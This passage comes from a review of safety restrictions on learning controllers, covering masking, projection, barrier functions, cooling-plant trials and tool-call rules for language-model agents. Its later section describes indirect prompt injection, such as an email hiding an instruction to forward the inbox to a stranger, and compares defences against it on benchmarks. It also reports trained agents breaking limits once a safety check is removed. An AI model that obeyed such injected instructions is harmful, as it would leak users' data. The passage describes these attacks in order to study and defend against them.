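| −2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the safe torques, so 0 is still twice as likely as −1. Random replacement makes these probabilities more even, so the agent explores more but exploits less of what it has learnt. Projection moves all the probability of the unsafe torques to the torque 0, at the edge of the safe set.

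The methods also require different things from the designer. Replacing an action with a fallback requires only a check of the proposed action and one action known to be safe. Masking requires the whole set of safe actions, so if the actions come as a list, the computer has to check every one. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "open the valve" and "sound the alarm".

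### Masking a continuous range of actions

A computer can't check a continuous range of torques one by one, so Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range to fit the safe one. If the agent can choose any torque from −2 to 2 and those from −1 to 1 are safe, the mask halves whatever torque the agent chooses. But their method requires the two ranges to have the same midpoint. If torques from −2 to 1 are safe, the agent can still only use those from −1 to 1.

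Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed this limitation. Their masks work for any convex set of actions, meaning one without dents or holes, if the computer can find its centre and boundary. The *ray mask* pulls each choice a towards the centre c of the safe set:

new action = c + (a − c) × (distance from c to the edge of the safe set) / (distance from c to the edge of the full range).

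Both distances are measured in the direction of a. If the safe torques run from −2 to 1, the centre is −0.5. A torque of 2 becomes 1, and a torque of 1 becomes 0.4. Torques below the centre stay the same because the safe range and the full range both end at −2.

The *generator mask* lets the agent choose a point in a cube and uses a linear formula to map it to a point in the safe set. The safe set must have a particular symmetrical shape, called a zonotope. The *distributional mask* cuts off the probability outside the safe set and scales up the rest, like the masking column in the table. It is the most direct equivalent of masking a list, but drawing a single action from the resulting distribution takes a random walk of many steps.

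In four simulated tasks, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, learnt faster and earned more reward with each of the three masks than without one. In one task, controlling a walking robot, the mask enforced a limit on the motors' power supply rather than a safety objective.

### Projection with a barrier function

For projection, the designer has to describe the safe actions in a form that a computer can search quickly. A *control barrier function*, h, assigns a number to each state that is zero or more inside the safe region and negative outside it. Unlike a Lyapunov function, which has to fall until the system reaches its target, it only has to stay at or above zero. An action is admissible if

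dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the region, h may fall quickly. It has to fall more slowly near the boundary, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. (Kushwaha and Biron write the same condition with the signs reversed.)

For the car in the previous section, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance that the car needs to stop:

h = d − v²/2b.

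If the car accelerates at rate a, then d shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance grows at rate va/b. So dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

a ≤ b(h/v − 1).

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop. With 70 metres of free road, h is 30 and the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². With 60 metres, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 50 metres, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and with 40 it must brake at the full 5 m/s². Projection reduces any proposed acceleration above the limit to the limit and leaves other proposals unchanged.

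When h is at least zero, the condition never requires more than 5 m/s² of braking, so some action always satisfies it. This is part of what makes h a valid barrier function. The distance d alone would not work, because by the time d reached zero, braking would be too late.

The condition is linear in a, so with squared distance the search is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve efficiently. Finding h is the hard part. Krasowski and colleagues note that it is especially difficult with moving obstacles, and that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

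### Projection with a predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger's *predictive safety filter* (2021) checks a proposed action by searching for a plan that starts with that action and ends in a *terminal set*, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The designer supplies this set and a model of the system.

When the agent proposes an action, the filter searches for sequences of L actions that the model predicts will keep every state safe and end in the terminal set. Among these, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal. The system executes only this first action, and the filter makes a new plan at the next step. If the filter can't find one, the system follows the rest of the old plan until it reaches the terminal set or the filter finds a new plan.

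Suppose the car makes a decision every half-second, and the terminal set contains the states in which it has stopped short of the obstacle. The car is travelling at 20 m/s with 54 metres of free road, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². Fulton and Platzer's rule would force the car to brake, because accelerating for half a second and then stopping takes 54.35 metres. The filter can instead reduce the acceleration to about 1.8 m/s² and plan to brake afterwards.

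If the plan covered only 4 seconds, however, the car could stop within that time only by braking at full strength from the start. The filter would then make it brake even if the obstacle were a kilometre away. A longer plan would solve this, as would a larger terminal set that included states where the car is moving but has enough room to stop.

A robust version of the filter plans for every disturbance up to a known limit, but Krasowski and colleagues say that for fast systems it is often practical only with a linear model. Moving obstacles are again a problem, because a terminal set that is safe now may not be safe later.

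### What the agent should learn from a changed action

After each step, a learning algorithm records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the system changed the action, the designer must choose which action to record. Suppose the agent proposes a torque of 2, the system applies 0 instead, and the reward is 5. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to record such a step.

| Kind of record | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
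|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 5 |
| Penalty | 2 | 5 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 2, and separately 0 | 5 minus a penalty, and separately 5 |

The best choice depends partly on the algorithm. PPO is *on-policy*, so it assumes the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy. In the earlier example, the policy picks zero torque 20 per cent of the time, but under projection the system applies it 80 per cent of the time. If PPO records the applied torques, its data do not reflect the policy it is updating. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as TD3, SAC and DQN, can learn from actions that their current policy would rarely choose.

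Naive records have a different weakness. Under projection, proposed actions of 1 and 2 both become 0 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 1 was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing* and study its effect on two designs.

In the first design, the projection is part of the environment, and the agent has to learn its effects from experience. In the second, the projection is the last layer of the policy's neural network, and the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action. For a proposal of 1 or 2, a small change leaves the executed action the same, so the calculation gives the agent no direction in which to improve.

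Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing harms the second design more, but that with suitable remedies this design matched or outperformed an improved version of the first in a range of environments. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with such penalties often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none, and that Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on a real quadrotor in 2025.

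### The pendulum and the quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods in simulation on a pendulum that had to stay upright and a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to hover at a fixed point. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane while random disturbances pushed it. For each task, they computed one safe region, which allowed for every disturbance up to a known limit, and used it for all three methods.

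They combined each method with five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for discrete actions. They trained each combination ten times.

None of the restricted agents violated the safety objective during training or afterwards. This shows the software did what the proof required, but it doesn't test the proof's assumptions, because the simulator drew the disturbances from the range the proof assumed. Without a restriction, two of the algorithms, TD3 and continuous PPO, still had violation rates of about 95 per cent on the quadrotor after training.

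Replacement with a random safe action earned more reward than masking or projection, averaged over the five algorithms. For four of the algorithms, the table gives the average quadrotor reward after training with naive records, where values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
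| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Replacement has the best average here too, but it is best for only two of the four algorithms. Masking is best with TD3, and projection is best with continuous PPO. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. For example, replacement's average of −0.13 has a standard deviation of 0.16.

Projection did worse partly because it leaves the system near the edge of the safe region, where few actions are safe at the next step and the agent's next proposal is likely to need correcting too. With SAC and naive records, projection changed 52 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 5 per cent for replacement. Rounding errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so projection still needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend projection mainly to designers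 who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

The choice of record mattered as much as the choice of method. On average, a constant penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. For PPO with a list of actions, the penalty raised the reward under projection from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of changed actions from 46 to 2 per cent. But with TD3 and random replacement, it lowered the reward slightly, from −0.19 to −0.21.

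Recording the safe action made PPO perform much worse, as the theory suggests. When the agent chose from a list of actions and the system replaced unsafe ones with randomly chosen safe ones, the reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the system ended up replacing 82 per cent of the agent's actions. The agent was still safe, but it had hardly learnt to control the quadrotor.

### How far the ranking extends

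On the pendulum, most combinations ended up with almost the same reward, so the ranking depends mainly on the other task. In both tasks, the agent also had to stay close to a single point inside the safe region, so safe behaviour and well-rewarded behaviour were similar. A drone that has to fly close to a building to deliver on time faces more conflict between safety and reward, and a random safe action could reduce its reward more.

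Krasowski and colleagues think their results probably transfer to real machines, because engineers often describe a complex machine with a small model and an added disturbance, but they want tests on harder tasks before drawing firmer conclusions about which method is best.

The earlier comparisons they cite don't give a single ranking either. In Brosowsky and colleagues' 2021 study of cruise control, agents learnt slightly faster with masking than with projection. In Wang's 2022 study of driving, the agent reached the goal more often with projection than with masking, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from. Fisac and colleagues argued in 2019 that, when the real environment is uncertain, replacing an unsafe action with the one that takes the system furthest from danger is better than projecting it.

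Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) give more support for replacement in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They use *run-time assurance* to mean a check that monitors an agent's actions and intervenes when necessary. One type switches to a backup controller, which is a form of replacement. The other makes the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition, which is a form of projection.

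In one study, researchers trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and found that backup controllers generally produced better agents than barrier corrections. They attribute this to the backup controller taking over only at the last moment, which leaves the agent freer to explore. As in the quadrotor task, PPO did badly when it recorded the corrected actions, and it never succeeded in one version of the docking task.

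Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate published comparisons of restricted and unrestricted agents. They found that some studies gave only the restricted agents easier starting positions, or tuned the settings only for those agents. After they corrected for such differences, almost all of the improvements attributed to the safety methods disappeared. Reports that restriction speeds up learning, including those from the earlier grid-world experiments, therefore need a check that both agents had the same starting conditions and amount of tuning.

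### Agents that come to depend on the check

An agent that always trains with a safety check may never learn to behave safely without it. To test for this, Hamilton and colleagues ran each finished policy 100 times with the check on and 100 times with it off. The table shows success rates for PPO agents trained with a backup controller, both with and without a penalty for interventions.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success with check | Success without check |
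|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents sometimes become dependent on the check. In two-dimensional docking, many agents failed once it was turned off, while the pendulum agents performed just as well without it. Agents with identical settings also differed, depending on the random numbers used in training. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it.

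Success rates may not show how much agents depend on the check. The spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that became stricter as it approached its target. In another version of the two-dimensional task, the check used a safe region defined in advance to determine when to intervene. Agents that trained with this check but no penalty docked in 85 per cent of tests with the check on and 83 per cent with it off, so they seemed not to depend on it. But with the check off, they committed an average of 155 safety violations in runs of about 230 steps. Agents that trained with the penalty committed about one violation in runs of about 700 steps.

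Agents trained with neither a check nor a penalty also committed an average of 132 violations per run, so the check alone did not cause this speeding. The reward encouraged both groups to be slow at the moment of docking, but not to obey the speed limit on the way there. The check enforced that limit only while it was on.

When tested without the check, the most effective agents overall were those that had trained without it and received a penalty for each violation. They had to commit violations to learn, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft. Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining a check with a penalty if training itself has to be safe. They also concluded that PPO benefits more from a check than SAC does, but the evidence for this is weaker because the designers of the docking tasks had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind and SAC struggled to learn to dock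 at all.

An agent's dependence on a check matters less if the check will always be there. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a check in both training and use. Its agents decide how to control a system and how long to wait before the next command. When the researchers removed the check and its penalty, the average wait of an agent balancing a pole on a cart fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, so it sent commands almost twice as often. The pole also strayed further from its target state. The average waits on a pendulum and a quadrotor fell by less, but the quadrotor strayed about three times as far from its target state. Since the researchers removed the check and the penalty together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

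## Cooling buildings and data centres: limits written by engineers

Nearly all the agents described so far learnt in simulators, where the designer knew the equations. Designers of controllers for large cooling plants usually don't have such equations, but the plants' operators know from experience which temperatures, flows and switching times the equipment can tolerate. DeepMind and Google used this kind of knowledge to limit learned controllers, first in Google's data centres and then in two commercial cooling systems.

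### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that it cut cooling energy by about 40 per cent, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted this figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out, so the companies let a new version control the cooling directly.

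*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this version chooses an action. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy consumption. The system discards any low-confidence action and any that breaks the operators' safety constraints. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy consumption.

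The data centre's own control system then checks the instruction against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. As long as this local check works, an error in the cloud software can't push a setting past the local limits.

Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and the on-site rules that previously ran the cooling then take over. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. The designers made these transfers gradual, since a sudden change of settings could cause trouble.

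Gamble and Gao report that energy efficiency rose by 12 per cent when direct control began, and was about 30 per cent above its earlier level after nine months. They had confined the system to a narrow operating range, which they say limited the savings, and they planned to widen the range later.

This account comes from the companies that built the system. It omits the constraints and how often the local check rejected an instruction. The savings are measured against past performance, so other changes in the data centres could have contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public description would also fit a controller that only predicts and optimises.

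### Turning managers' knowledge into allowed actions

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a related system in far more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They say its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. They worked with Trane, a provider of building-management systems, on two *chiller plants*, which cool the water used to cool the air in large buildings. Fixed rules normally control such a plant. The agent could replace these rules' settings every five minutes, and its reward was the negative of the plant's energy consumption.

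The agent chose 12 settings at a time. The table shows the ranges for some of them at one site.

| Setting | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each chiller | 40 to 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) |
| Chillers running in normal cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Flow of water to the cooling towers | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |

In discussions with Trane and the facility managers, the researchers arrived at 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint limits the settings, so software can check it before sending a command and guarantee that the agent never breaks it. An observation constraint limits the sensor readings that follow. For example, the temperature of the water supply might have to stay at or below 45°F. That temperature depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs, so the agent has to predict it.

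At each step, the agent generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that meet the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predict the energy consumption and the 24 constrained quantities for each combination. For an upper limit u, the agent keeps a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. If the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6, the agent keeps the combination when σ is 0.3 but rejects it when σ is 0.6. From the combinations that remain, it usually picks the one with the best energy prediction, again allowing for uncertainty. One time in twenty it explores, but only among the same combinations.

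This is a form of masking, but part of the mask is learnt. The action constraints don't depend on the networks' predictions, but the observation constraints hold only if those predictions are right. The researchers also retrained the networks every day, so an action allowed in a given state one day could be forbidden in the same state the next.

Such a filter can fail if its networks base their predictions on the plant's state and ignore the agent's actions. Early versions did this because the fixed rules that had produced most of the data rarely changed their settings. In a given state, these networks predict the same temperature for every action, so the filter accepts all actions or none. The networks also agree with one another, so σ stays low and does not reveal the error.

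The researchers found the problem by testing the networks against a few dozen relationships that engineers expected, which the usual measures of accuracy hadn't revealed. For example, two chillers should use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling. The researchers then chose the inputs more carefully and trained the networks only on data from the agent's own decisions, although they had about ten times as much data from the fixed rules.

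The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but some decisions had effects that lasted much longer. A chiller must not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the agent would need to predict whether the others could provide enough cooling for that long. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules for the number of chillers, based on engineering knowledge and past data. They also dropped a plan to let the agent choose the order in which chillers turned on and off, because the effects of that order lasted for weeks.

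### Constraints that were wrong or hard to state

Facility managers can easily say whether a particular situation is acceptable, but they had never needed to list every constraint in a form a computer could use. Some were complicated. For example, one temperature limit was a nested formula of minimums and maximums, involving other measurements and values the manager could change.

During the trials, the constraints sometimes conflicted and left the agent with no allowed action, so control returned to the fixed rules. At other times, the fixed rules used settings that the agent would have chosen but was not allowed to. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers violated them. The researchers worked with Trane to relax the constraints causing these problems.

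Engineers can spot a constraint that is too strict from missing actions or lost savings, but a missing constraint is harder to notice because the agent behaves normally until it does something harmful.

A constraint can also depend on a faulty sensor. In one case, the water supply had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor in the main pipe. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher, so the agent could set that chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F in the main pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because the agent had learnt to correct for a miscalibrated sensor. But if the main pipe's sensor had read 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have supplied water at 47°F while appearing to meet the limit.

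### The live experiments

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each experiment lasted three months. The agent and the fixed rules controlled the plant on alternate days so that both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

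The agent used about 9 per cent less energy than the fixed rules at one site, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies as the campus, and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned the fixed rules beforehand, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. The agent saved the most energy in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had spare capacity and the agent had more choice.

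This is much stronger evidence of savings than a comparison with past performance. The evidence on safety is weaker. The agent met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the fixed rules did. If the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, the facility could take control, and an operator then had to flip a switch before the agent could resume. The trials were too short to measure how much each precaution contributed.

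### How engineers' limits differ from a proof

Fulton and Platzer proved that a car that follows its braking rule will always be able to stop, provided that their equations are accurate. Luo and colleagues have no such theorem. Their software guarantees that a chiller's temperature setting stays between 40 and 52°F, but not that every permitted combination of settings will keep the building cool on a hot afternoon. No one computed a safe region for the plant. The fallback is a set of rules that engineers trust from long use, although some of the constraints were also violated under these rules during the trials.

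The experiments also tested only a few of the policies that the constraints allowed. The agent nearly always picked the settings predicted to use the least energy, so the trials show little about the thousands of other combinations that passed the filter. If a programming error had reversed the sign of the reward, the agent would have looked for the most wasteful settings. A restriction in the strict sense would keep the plant safe even then, but nobody tested whether these constraints would.

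Some researchers are trying to prove that learned control of this equipment is safe. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses data to estimate a bound on how strongly a building's temperatures can respond to changes, and calculates a similar bound for the trained neural network. It uses these bounds to certify that temperatures stay within a safe range, with a margin of about 2°C, if disturbances remain below a known limit. The paper validates this only in simulation, and the certificate depends on the estimates being right. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes projecting unsafe actions onto safe ones and testing each policy in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of the data centre, before using it.

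### Later deployments and what went wrong

Companies have continued to report savings. For example, Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that fan energy use fell by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent in one pilot region. But the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms.

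One of the longer trials took place in 2024 at a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of past data from each of two server rooms, so it didn't have to explore in the rooms themselves. The reward included penalties for high temperatures, and training discouraged actions unlike those in the data. The operators let the policy control 4 of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room at first, then 6, and finally all of them.

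Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no safety violations in over 2,000 hours. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that penalties in the reward don't guarantee that every decision stays within the limits, so the safety evidence comes mainly from the operating record. That record doesn't rule out occasional violations. If they occurred at random once every four weeks on average, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. The hours also cover different rooms and numbers of units, so the record for full control is shorter.

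A trial in an occupied house in Indiana shows that an agent can keep to its limits and still cause problems. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let a learning agent adjust a heat pump's thermostat for a month in winter. A simple check prevented it from setting the thermostat below 17°C. The occupants still reported discomfort three times. One report came on the second day, when the house became cold. The other two came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time.

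The agent used 20.9 per cent less energy than a thermostat alone, but only 8.0 per cent less after the researchers adjusted for indoor temperature. This suggests more than half the saving came from keeping the house cooler, which the 17°C limit allowed.

The agent planned how much power to use, but it could control the heat pump only through the thermostat, which had its own sensor in a different place. The heating often stopped earlier than planned, and the agent learnt from the distorted results. Over the month, it also came to predict that sunshine would cool the house. Communication and measurement failures interrupted the trial five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if a command gets lost but the software records it as carried out, the agent learns from an action that never happened. They recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before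 using the data.

*Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that Amazon used to recommend when more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units should use outdoor air. The agents could recommend values for only two settings, each within a fixed range, such as 40 to 75°F for the maximum outdoor temperature. Even so, building operators reviewed the recommendations and entered them by hand, partly because they didn't yet trust the algorithm.

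The other reason was security. A connection that let the software change these two settings would also have given it access to more critical ones, including some that could disable a unit completely. The fixed ranges applied only to the agents' recommendations, so they could not have restricted access to those other settings.

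## General-purpose AI agents: rules on tool calls and proposals for proof

The engineers at the cooling plants could list the settings their agent controlled and give each one a range. A general-purpose AI agent may have to answer email, book travel, write software and pay bills, sometimes in a single task. It is built around a *large language model*, a neural network that has learnt from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Nobody has modelled everything such an agent could affect. Designers have therefore mostly restricted how the agent uses software tools, which they can check. Some researchers also want a proof about the consequences of the agent's actions.

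### What the agent's actions are

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments, such as

send_money(recipient = "Bob", amount = 100).

Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or ends the task. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes this in the usual terms of states, actions and policies. The calls are the actions, and the language model is the policy because it picks the next call based on the user's instruction and what the agent has observed so far.

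Separate software carries out the calls, so a designer can put a check between the model and the tools. The check blocks any call that a rule forbids. The model doesn't change and may keep proposing forbidden calls, but the model and the check together form a policy that never executes one. This is the replacement method from the control benchmarks, usually with an error message in place of the forbidden action. It also works for a model that the designer can't retrain or inspect.

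Unlike the drone, a language model has usually finished training before anyone writes the rules. The rules restrict what the model does once deployed, but they would hold equally well if it kept learning.

### A rule about payments

*AgentSpec* is a small language for writing such rules. In its main example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. The user has a son named Bob and often sends him money, but a new employee might have the same name. The rule has three parts:

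| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to use the transfer tool |
| Check | The recipient is not a family member |
| Enforcement | Ask the user before going ahead |

If the agent is about to pay the son, the check fails and the payment goes through. If it is about to pay the employee, the check succeeds, and the software pauses and prompts the user.

The rule depends on a short program that checks whether the recipient is a family member. If this program looks for the name "Bob" in a list of relatives, it will also accept the employee. If it compares account numbers, it can distinguish the two, but it will not identify the son as family when he opens a new account. The rule also sets no limit on the amount. It covers only the transfer tool, so an agent that could also buy gift cards would need another rule.

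Instead of asking the user, the designer can have the software stop the agent, carry out an action chosen in advance, or ask the language model to reconsider. The last option provides no guarantee, because the model again decides what to do.

### What the AgentSpec tests found

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on agents that write code, a simulated household robot and a simulated car. For the code agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the unflagged programs, 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding these, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or about 91 per cent. The researchers, acting as the user, then let 58 of the flagged programs run because these were harmless.

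The robot received ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. It completed up to 79 per cent of the tasks in a category without rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. One rule, which allowed pouring only onto listed items such as houseplants, prevented 96 dangerous tasks by itself. The car had broken traffic laws in eight scenarios, for example by entering an intersection on a red light, but obeyed them in all eight once the rules were in force.

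Checking the rules took less than 3 milliseconds, while the code agent needed 25 seconds for an average task. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of danger that the tests covered. The tests therefore show that the software enforces its rules with little delay, but not how it would deal with a danger that nobody had described.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules flagged 87 per cent of the risky programs and kept the car within the law in five of the eight scenarios. For the robot, the researchers report a recall of 71 per cent, which would mean that the rules missed almost three in ten dangers, but elsewhere they say that the rules stopped 96 per cent.

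Some of o1's rules were too narrow or too broad. A rule for protecting system files covered only the files named in its examples, while a rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering plants.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Unlike AgentSpec, which permits any call that no rule forbids, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any call that no rule allows. It is designed to stop *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the language model follows them as if they came from the user.

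In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model tries to do so. The rules at that point allow the agent only to search for the to-do list, read recent emails, look up the user's Slack details and send Slack messages to the user's own account. No rule allows sending email, so the software returns an error and the agent goes on to post the summary.

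Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It writes them before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered. The agent may later need more tools, as it did when it opened the to-do list, so the model can also propose changes to the rules.

Let A(R) be the set of calls that a list of rules R allows. A proposed new list R′ takes effect automatically only if

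A(R′) ⊆ A(R),

which means that it allows no call that the old list didn't. A *solver*, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this. Any other change needs approval. Adding the Slack tool therefore needs approval, but limiting it to the user's own account doesn't. If the hidden instruction tricks the language model into proposing a rule that allows email, the solver detects the new permission. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

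Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. They report that the agents did their tasks about as well as before.

In these tests, however, the software imitated a careless user by approving every new permission. The solver therefore stopped nothing, and the low rates show how well the language model chose the rules. When the initial rules stayed fixed, 2.5 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious address. Only 6 per cent of the proposed changes needed approval, so reviewing them wouldn't take much of a user's time.

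### Writing the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues go further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with CaMeL, a system in which a language model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads any outside data. Text in an email therefore can't add a step to the program. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program uses a restricted form of Python, and the software that runs it labels each piece of data with its origin and checks these labels before each tool call.

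Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The program fetches the email, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment. A hidden instruction in the email to forward the inbox has no effect. A forged account number would still reach the payment tool, because the program takes the number from the email, but a rule can require the user to confirm any account number that came from an email.

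This approach makes an agent less flexible. The agent has difficulty with a request to carry out a to-do list in an email, because the steps are in the email and not in the request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the model also has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing that output, so the designer must document its format in advance.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL and Progent with a newer system on AgentDojo's 629 attacks and 97 harmless tasks:

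| System | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 (0%) | 29 (30%) |
| Progent | 24 (3.8%) | 59 (61%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 (0.6%) | 59 (61%) |

*AgentSys* (2026), which presents another competing system, also found that no attacks on CaMeL succeeded and that CaMeL completed 30 per cent of harmless tasks. Developers of rival systems ran both tests, and the results also depend on the language model and on how well the testers adapted each system to the benchmark. Progent's attack success rate was higher than in its own paper, perhaps partly because Shi and colleagues had left out two of the attacks as beyond its scope.

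CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) measured 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 for an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL read and wrote almost three times as much text on the median task, which makes it more expensive because language model providers charge by the amount of text.

### Cheaper successors

Several systems from 2026 try to reduce these drawbacks. ToolFence immediately approves tool calls that match a plan made in advance, and has a language model review only the others. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds per task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

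*CapLite* (2026) presents a system for protecting agents that run on small language models. In its tests, none of 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded, while 20 succeeded on CaMeL and 676 on Progent. CapLite used less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL, and also less than an unprotected agent. But under attack, agents with CapLite completed only about 29 per cent of their tasks, compared with 41 per cent for agents with Progent.

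*NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies these checks before use. It recommends the system for organisations that can't accept any successful attack, although the system reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 8.3 percentage points. That difference is only four of the 48 test runs, so the true reduction could be quite different. A cruder defence, which removes whole tools at the start of each task, reduced the share by 20.8 points and still let 11.8 per cent of attacks through. Like the risk limits for the drone, these systems differ mainly in how much useful work they give up for safety.

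### Harm built from permitted steps

If an agent may transfer up to 500 dollars at a time without asking, it can send 4,000 dollars in ten transfers of 400 without breaking the rule. The risk of each transfer is acceptable on its own, but the risks add up, so the software again has to keep track of what has happened. If the 500-dollar limit applies to the total over the last 24 hours, the software blocks the second transfer.

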